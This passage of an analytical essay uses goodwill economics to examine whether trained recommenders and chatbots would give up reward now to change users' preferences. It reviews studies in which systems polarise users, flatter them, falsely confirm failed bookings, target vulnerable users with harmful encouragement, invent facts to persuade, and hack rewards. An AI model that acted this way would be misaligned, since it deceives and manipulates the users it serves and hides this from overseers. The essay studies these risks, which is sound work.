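| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
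| Whole interaction | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, modified objective | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Whole interaction, modified objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning over the whole interaction raised engagement by 31%, but the recommendations now had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial tastes. If the one-step recommender was well trained, it was already getting as much engagement as it could from users' current tastes at each step, so the extra engagement must have come from changing those tastes to ones that were easier to satisfy. This counts as investing in preferences, at least in simulation. The one-step recommender also shifted users' tastes in the same direction, though much less, so some of the influence was only a side effect.

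The modified objective reduced the long-planning recommender's engagement by 30% and kept users much closer to their initial tastes. The researchers also repeated the training with a model of users learned from 7,500 recorded interactions. The unmodified recommender still moved users away from their initial tastes, even though it was trained only on that model. A company could therefore train such a recommender from its existing records, without first experimenting on its users.

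Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a recommender would act on the incentive to change users' preferences. Real users' preferences might be harder to change, or changing them might not make the users easier to please.

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes another simulation, by Evans and Kasirzadeh. They assumed that political posts from the other side make people more extreme, as one study of social media had found. A simple Q-learning recommender learned to use this effect to polarise users. People presumably click less on posts they disagree with, so this recommender probably also gave up clicks at first.

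### Leaving preferences out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the method of scoring a recommender by a user's original opinions. The designer first decides which parts of the world the system shouldn't use to increase its reward. Training then counts the effects of the system's actions on reward, except those that pass through these parts.

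In their simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is slow and earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns nothing, and then take the short path. An ordinary agent does this, giving up a guaranteed point now for 10 in the next step. The researchers' agent is scored as if the person had stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it is allowed to use an opening it didn't create.

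The researchers then applied the method to Krueger and colleagues' news site. They left each recommender's own training unchanged but altered the score used to choose which recommenders to copy. They replaced readers' actual interests in that score with their initial interests, the interests they would have had after random recommendations, or a simple forecast of how interests grow. All three versions slowed the change in readers' interests by a similar amount, which the paper graphs but doesn't quantify. Accuracy barely fell, and training took at most 15% longer.

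Interests still changed considerably. Readers in this simulation become more interested in anything they see, so even a recommender that chose topics at random changed their interests. An accurate recommender changed them faster because it showed each reader the same topics more often. The method removed the recommender's incentive to change readers' interests, but the recommender still influenced them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method makes a system safe only if the side effects of its ordinary behaviour are harmless, which is hard to prove. They suggest that people's political views might be fairly robust to such side effects, because they already withstand influence from many directions.

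The method has another weakness, which follows from Krueger and colleagues' results. In the terms of Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation, this incentive would be hidden rather than removed, because the system can still change people's interests and training only leaves out the benefit of doing so. If a company then chose among such recommenders by their real click counts, its choice could reveal the incentive again.

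Farquhar and colleagues treat it as wrong for a recommender to influence readers' interests but acceptable for it to earn their loyalty with good service, so they protected interests and deliberately left the incentive to earn loyalty in place. Readers' loyalty changed about as fast as before. To an economist, earning loyalty is also an investment, and a recommender could reasonably give up a click today to bring a satisfied reader back tomorrow. In the simulation, readers become loyal only by getting posts they click on. Real people also come back out of habit or because leaving is a nuisance, and a system rewarded for return visits could gain from all three.

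### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, directly on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the model's replies. Each round of training used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

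Within a few rounds, the chatbot was telling users what they wanted to hear, even when that was harmful. It encouraged people with addictions and agreed with extreme political opinions. When a booking tool failed, it told users their booking had gone through. Larger models from Google's Gemma family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training. An average over all users could likewise miss an investment in their preferences if the system invested only in the few people who were easiest to influence.

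The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of booking.

Most of this behavior is pleasing users rather than investing in their preferences. The therapy and political conversations lasted for one reply, so there was no later reward to invest in. The closest case to investment is a two-step task in which users asked whether to try something risky, such as gambling. The simulated users who went ahead had a good time and gave higher ratings afterwards, and the chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. It was influencing users' actions to get better ratings later. But leaving out the dangers may also have pleased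 users immediately, so the results don't show that the chatbot gave up any immediate reward.

Williams and colleagues call this behaviour feedback gaming and reserve stronger terms for cases where a system changes people more deeply and for longer. They also tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, not a lack of incentive. Methods for training language models over many steps have improved greatly since 2024, so this result is weak evidence about what current models would learn.

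The researchers also let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. This written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies, so we can't tell from it whether the model was planning to influence anyone.

### Flattery and later demand

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,364 Americans on how flattery affects real people over time. For three weeks, most of them talked about personal matters every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. A control group had no chatbot.

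People in all groups somewhat preferred taking personal problems to friends and family over taking them to an AI. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the agreeable chatbot than among users of the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the study. Users of the agreeable chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people.

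The chatbots stored nothing from one conversation to the next, so users had no saved history to lose by leaving. People still felt better understood by the agreeable chatbot as the weeks went on. The change must have happened in the users, because the chatbot kept no information about them.

This experiment shows that flattery can raise later demand for a chatbot, but it doesn't show a system investing in people's preferences, because the researchers told the chatbot to agree with people and no reward depended on whether they came back. The experiment also can't provide a depreciation rate, because it measured people while they were still using the chatbots.

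In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles briefly, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Flattery therefore seems to win immediate approval and increase later demand. A chatbot trained only to please people now could increase later demand without sacrificing any immediate approval, and its behaviour might look the same as that of one trained to bring people back.

A useful test would need a situation where getting reward now conflicts with getting more later. For instance, if a user shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw, praise would probably get a better rating today, while an honest answer might earn more trust over the following months. A chatbot trained for long-term reward might therefore be more honest than one trained for immediate ratings. Giving up reward now isn't always a sign of manipulation, just as an insurer could give up money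 now by paying claims promptly and keep customers as a result.

### Rewards that look ahead

Some companies already reward their systems for what users do later. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes how Pinterest rewards its recommender for a discounted sum of what a user does in the rest of a session. Pinterest penalizes the system when someone looks at an item for less than a second, because such users are more likely to leave. It also rewards the system for connecting people with new uses for the site, since retention depends on more than reinforcing existing preferences. Pinterest therefore rewards the system for developing new interests, whether or not the system ever gives up a click to do so.

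ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the video app Douyin, has published a direct comparison of planning over short and long horizons. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that offers users a few cents to watch an advertisement. The system's reward is the advertising revenue minus a weighted cost of these payments. A session usually allows 6 to 20 offers over about an hour, and it ends as soon as a user ignores one.

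An offer can affect the next one in several ways. Users who accept their first bonus often become keener for a while and then tire of the advertisements. A large bonus may also lead them to expect more next time. The system therefore discounts later profit by the clock. If an offer comes *t* minutes later, its profit counts for 2^(−*t*/*h*) as much, where the designers choose the half-life *h*. With a half-life of 30 minutes, a profit half an hour away would count half. (This is a discount on future reward, and it doesn't measure how fast the bonus's effect on the user fades.)

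Using past data, the researchers compared versions of the system that looked ahead with versions that considered only the current offer. With one learning method, the estimated gain in profit was 15.0% for the version that looked ahead and 12.6% for the other. This estimate keeps every later situation as it was in the records, so it leaves out any gain from changing how users respond. A second estimate, which includes later effects, gave gains of 12.6% and 8.5%, respectively.

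The company also ran live tests, in which a system that looked ahead earned 7.7% more profit per user than one that considered one offer at a time, while spending about the same on bonuses. On another version of the app, the gain over a different one-step system was 10.2%. The systems also used different learning methods, so looking ahead may explain only part of these gains.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a trained system invest in real people, but it doesn't quite. A system that considered only the current offer would also pay people to watch profitable advertisements, so the bonus alone isn't evidence of investing. A system that looked ahead could pay more than the current advertisement justifies, to keep the session going, or less, to keep expectations low. Either would give up some profit on the current offer. But the live tests report profit per user rather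 than profit on each offer, so they don't show whether the system earned less on some offers to earn more on later ones.

Any effect on users may also have been brief. The main live tests, each with more than 10 million users per group, found no significant change in long-term user measures over 7 or 30 days. But both groups in each test received bonuses, so the tests compared only two ways of allocating them. If being paid to watch advertisements had changed what both groups expected from the app, the tests would not have detected it.

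## When would giving up reward now pay an AI system?

None of the studies of trained systems found clear evidence of a system giving up reward from a real person now to get more later. The goodwill model can at least show when the later reward would outweigh the sacrifice.

Take the chatbot that is honest about a flawed business plan, and suppose it talks to the user once a week. Its honesty costs it *C* points in this week's ratings and earns it *b* extra points next week, because the user trusts it more. After that the effect fades by a fraction δ each week, and the discount rate is *r* a week. In today's terms the extra points are worth

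*b*/(1 + *r*) + *b*(1 − δ)/(1 + *r*)² + *b*(1 − δ)²/(1 + *r*)³ + … = *b*/(*r* + δ),

because each term is (1 − δ)/(1 + *r*) times the one before. The sacrifice therefore pays if

*C* < *b*/(*r* + δ).

The honest answer might lower the chatbot's current rating by 0.3 points and raise next week's ratings by 0.05. If that effect fades by 10% a week, the later gains add up to about 0.5 points, so the chatbot does better by answering honestly. If the effect fades by 20% a week, the gains add up to only about 0.25 points, and the chatbot would do better to praise the plan.

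The rule above is the goodwill condition in another form. Nerlove and Arrow's firm stops buying goodwill when π′(*K*∗) = β(*r* + δ), or β = π′(*K*∗)/(*r* + δ). The price of a unit of goodwill, β, corresponds to the sacrifice, and the extra profit from that unit, π′(*K*∗), corresponds to *b*. The firm keeps buying until the last unit just breaks even, whereas the rule is about a single sacrifice.

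### Ten weeks or 690

A system should give up at most 1/(*r* + δ) weeks' worth of the initial gain. The table shows this limit for three rates of fading (δ) from research on brands: 10% a week for television advertising, 50% a year for Lambin's European brands, and 2.6% a year for experience with a grocery brand.

| Discounting | Fades 10% a week | Fades 50% a year | Fades 2.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
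| None | 10 | 76 | 1,974 |
| 5% a year | 9.9 | 71 | 692 |
| 10% a year | 9.8 | 66 | 427 |
| γ = 0.99 a week | 9.1 | 43 | 94 |
| γ = 0.9 a week | 4.7 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

At a discount rate of 5% a year, then, the system can give up reward worth up to about 10, 70 or 690 weeks of the initial gain without losing overall. These numbers are only an illustration. The rates describe brands, not chatbots, and the television study assumed the 10% figure without measuring it.

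As with goodwill, discounting hardly matters when the effect fades fast. But when the effect fades at 2.6% a year, *r* makes up 65% of *r* + δ, and doubling the interest rate cuts the value by more than a third.

The last two rows matter more for AI, because the designer of a learning system chooses the discount factor. Even a γ of 0.99, applied every week, amounts to a discount rate of about 69% a year, and it cuts the value of the most durable effect from 692 weeks to 94. With a γ of 0.9, an effect that lasts for decades is worth less than twice as much as one that mostly disappears within months. Building lasting attachment could therefore be worthwhile for a company with ordinary investors but not for the system it trains.

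### What the rule leaves out

Users may leave for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, which has the same effect as extra depreciation. If 2% of users leave each week, the limits at 5% interest fall from 9.9, 71 and 692 weeks to about 8, 29 and 46. The average user then stays for about a year, so a preference that lasts for life is of little use to the chatbot.

But the sacrifice might itself persuade a user to stay, and then the system gains all the later reward from that user, not just the extra *b*. With the same 2% leaving rate, a one-time increase of one percentage point in a user's chance of staying next week is worth about half a week's total reward, which makes retention an attractive investment.

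For a learner that maximises its average reward, a sacrifice with a one in ten chance of working is worthwhile only if the immediate loss is at most a tenth of what would be acceptable if success were certain. Noise is a bigger obstacle than risk, because the learner has to discover that the sacrifice is worthwhile. Suppose a user approves of half of all replies. A sacrifice lowers that by 10 percentage points once, then raises it by 2 points the next week, with the gain fading at 10% a week. The total gain is almost twice the loss, but it is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss, a researcher would need about 390 conversations in each of two groups. Detecting the gain with the same probability would take about 2,500 users in each group, followed for 20 weeks. A learning system faces the same noise, so it will usually detect the immediate loss of approval from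 honesty long before the later gain.

Evidence from companies fits this. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than heart emojis. Zhu and colleagues chose among candidate replies by the predicted chance that a user of Ash would return, but the prediction barely differed between replies.

Giving up reward now also gains less when reward is already near its maximum, just as a firm that already has most of the customers can't add many more. If a user already approves of 95% of replies, *b* can't be more than 5 percentage points, and with 10% weekly fading no sacrifice can earn back more than half of one approval. Ash's signals for return are also yes or no, so making someone more attached adds nothing if they would have come back tomorrow anyway. A system with such rewards would gain most from people who are undecided.

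Finally, the later reward has to reach the same learner. Krueger and colleagues removed the incentive to invest in their simple tests by moving learners between environments, and frequent updates could have a similar effect. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That is about one every ten weeks. A system that learned only from reward arriving while it was in service would miss most of the return on a lasting change in its users, though the company would still receive it. But if stored records link each reply to what the user did months later, the company can train the next version to imitate the replies that led to later reward.

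### How far ahead training looks

Training may count only a limited number of later weeks, *m*. The rule then becomes

*C* < *b*(1 − ρ^*m*)/(*r* + δ), where ρ = (1 − δ)/(1 + *r*).

Artzrouni and Cassagnard derive the same expression for the first unit of goodwill bought by a firm that knows when it will stop. With interest at 5% a year, the limits in weeks of the initial gain are:

| Later reward that counts | Fades 10% a week | Fades 50% a year | Fades 2.6% a year |
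|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 week | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 weeks | 6.5 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| 1 year | 9.9 | 37 | 50 |
| All | 9.9 | 71 | 692 |

If reward stops at the end of a conversation, the first row applies, and training gives the system no reason to give up reward now to make someone want to come back, however strong that effect would be. A one-week horizon gives it some reason, but the system gains nothing extra if the effect lasts for decades rather than a week.

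The same rule applies within a conversation, with turns in place of weeks. *CollabLLM* (2025) notes that developers typically train language models on the reward for the next turn, which favours answering immediately over asking what the user wants. Wu, Galley and colleagues instead trained a small model on simulated conversations, scoring each reply by how well the conversation later went, including the quality of the finished work and how much the user had to read. They tried looking one, two and three turns ahead, and looking further generally helped. The model learned to ask questions, such as whether the conclusion of an article should keep the tone of the introduction. When 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, this training raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut their time by 10.4%.

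Asking a question is an investment because it gives up some immediate reward for a better result later. But the model invested in learning the user's preferences, which it had no need to change.

Training over whole conversations has continued in 2026. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for complete conversations with a simulated user, itself a trained model. The simulated user stays fixed throughout the agent's training, so the agent can't learn to build up a lasting attachment across conversations. A longer horizon evidently doesn't stop a system from optimizing a badly chosen reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the reward is the average score of all the replies in a conversation, yet the trained system kept exploiting weaknesses in the scoring, for example by asking several questions in one reply.

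There are fewer examples of training aimed at results beyond a single conversation. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) trains an agent to write notes about a user's preferences to help it in future sessions. But another language model scores the notes on how completely they cover what the user has just revealed, so the reward is immediate and doesn't depend on whether later sessions go well.

Ash comes closer, because its training counts whether users return within one, three or seven days, which roughly matches the one-week row of the table. A return counts only if the user has been away for at least eight hours. In the live test, users also agreed with the chatbot more and expressed more appreciation, so there is no sign that it gave up immediate approval to bring them back. In simulation, rewarding agreement alone produced 95% of the gain in predicted retention that the full mix of signals did.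 Pleasing people now may be the easiest way to get them to return, in which case *C* is zero or negative and there is no sacrifice to recover.

In April 2025, after withdrawing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* added that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Neither document describes return visits as a reward in training. However, OpenAI also looks at usage patterns when it tests a new version on a small number of users, and choosing versions based on those patterns could reveal a hidden incentive even if training scores only single replies.

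*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models optimised for people's well-being, states that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and struggle to turn them into training signals. That seems true of most published work, but the obstacles are practical, and Ash has already partly overcome them.

### Choosing whom to invest in

The rule treats an AI system like an advertiser. One difference is that a television advertiser pays to reach everyone watching, while a chatbot can treat each user differently. Suppose the system gives up 1 point of reward for each user it makes a sacrifice for, and only one user in 20 responds, with a gain worth 10 points. The system would lose half a point per user on average if it made the sacrifice for everyone, but would gain a net 9 points per user if it did so only for those who respond.

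Targeting individual users strengthens the incentive to give up reward now, provided the system can tell who will respond. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users could identify such users even when only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement.

It is less clear that tailoring the message itself has much effect. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations with people in one group, had a summary of a long questionnaire filled in by each person in a second, and had no information about people in the third. Repeated use changed how close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful and competent they found it, more than personalisation did, but personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The paper also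 describes earlier studies with conflicting results. Personalisation added little to political persuasion in one, while messages matched to people's personalities or politics were clearly more effective in another.

If repeated use is what matters most, a chatbot may not need to sacrifice anything to make people feel closer to it.

### The price of influence

The easier it is to influence people, the lower *C* is and the stronger the incentive. Carroll and colleagues argue that, in general, an AI system that can easily influence people will often have a reason to do so, while one that hardly affects them will not.

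*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with human campaigners. Most of the difficulty was getting people to talk to the chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement for it on Meta's platforms, only 73 had a conversation in which they said at least two things. A popular assistant doesn't have this problem, because its users already talk to it.

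These costs are in dollars, whereas a learner gives up reward. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded two small models only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the other. On one test set, invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six. The reward didn't penalise inventing facts, so the models gave up nothing by doing it.

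A short training horizon gives only limited protection against a system changing what people want. If the reply that scores best today also changes what someone wants, the system will learn to give it even when later outcomes don't count in training.

### Talking back

Unlike an advertisement, an AI system can answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o changed people's political opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model did, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. This greater persuasiveness raises *b*, so two-way conversation also strengthens the incentive.

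Some of AI's advantage in persuasion comes from the quantity of information it provides. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

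*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after one month. If the effect faded steadily, it lost about a fifth of its strength each week, which gives a half-life of about three weeks. By the break-even rule, it would be worth giving up at most about five weeks of the initial gain to produce such an effect, half the figure for television advertising. Hackenburg and colleagues found an even larger drop, from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, when they contacted people again.

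These were opinions about politics after one or two conversations. Attachment to an assistant that someone uses every day could last much longer, because each use may renew it, as happens with coffee brands.

### Users who see it coming

In Klemperer's model, customers who expect a price rise respond less to a discount. Users' foresight should similarly weaken an AI system's incentive to give up reward now, since a user who suspects that a chatbot is being agreeable to keep them coming back will probably trust it less.

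There is little evidence that users look ahead like this. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the behaviour of the flattering version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company released it, partly because the small number of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the release began. So people can object to a large, sudden change, but they may not notice a gradual one.

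Another difference is that an AI system's user may get nothing when the system gives up reward, whereas a low introductory price benefits customers even if they don't foresee the later rise. The calm reader who is shown angry posts, for example, gets worse service on the first day and is angrier afterwards. An honest answer about a business plan also loses the system approval at first, but it helps the user.

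### Gains that go to rivals

An investment is worth less if competitors share the return. Qiu and Mei suggest that advertising for a whole category of products, like the "Got Milk?" campaign, suits industry associations and dominant companies, because most of the extra sales from a small firm's campaign would go to its rivals.

Something similar may apply to chatbots. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, an agreeable chatbot weakened people's preference for taking personal problems to friends and family over an AI, which could benefit any assistant. If a user divides their time equally among four assistants and each receives a quarter of the gain, the limit at 10% weekly fading drops from 9.9 weeks to 2.5.

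An AI system has less incentive to give up reward now if the preference it builds in users also benefits rivals. This matters less for a market leader, and hardly at all if users are attached to one assistant's personality or to what it remembers. An experiment could distinguish a general preference from attachment to one assistant by testing whether people who have used an agreeable chatbot also become keener on a rival's. The existing studies mostly follow people with a single assistant, so they can't show how much of the gain would go to rivals.

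### No price to raise

A firm can charge loyal customers more, as British insurers did year after year. A chatbot trained on ratings can't raise a price, because it gets at most one approval per reply. It can benefit from loyalty only by getting approval more often or bringing people back more often. This weakens the incentive to give up reward now, because the return stops growing once the user approves of nearly everything.

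The system might still gain from users who expect less. Wu and colleagues' reward subtracts something for each piece of text the user has to read or write. A system trained on such a reward would score higher with a user who was content with a short, careless answer, much as a firm can let quality decline once its customers are captive. Wu and colleagues' model could not learn this across conversations, because its reward covered only one conversation at a time.

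Harvesting without a price may also be safer for the system. A higher premium gives customers a reason to look elsewhere, but users who have become easier to please don't see a higher bill. The company can still raise its subscription fee or sell more advertising, but that income affects the system only if the company includes it in the reward, as ByteDance did when it trained a system on advertising profit. The system would then have something close to a price, and the most it could gain from an attached user would be much higher.
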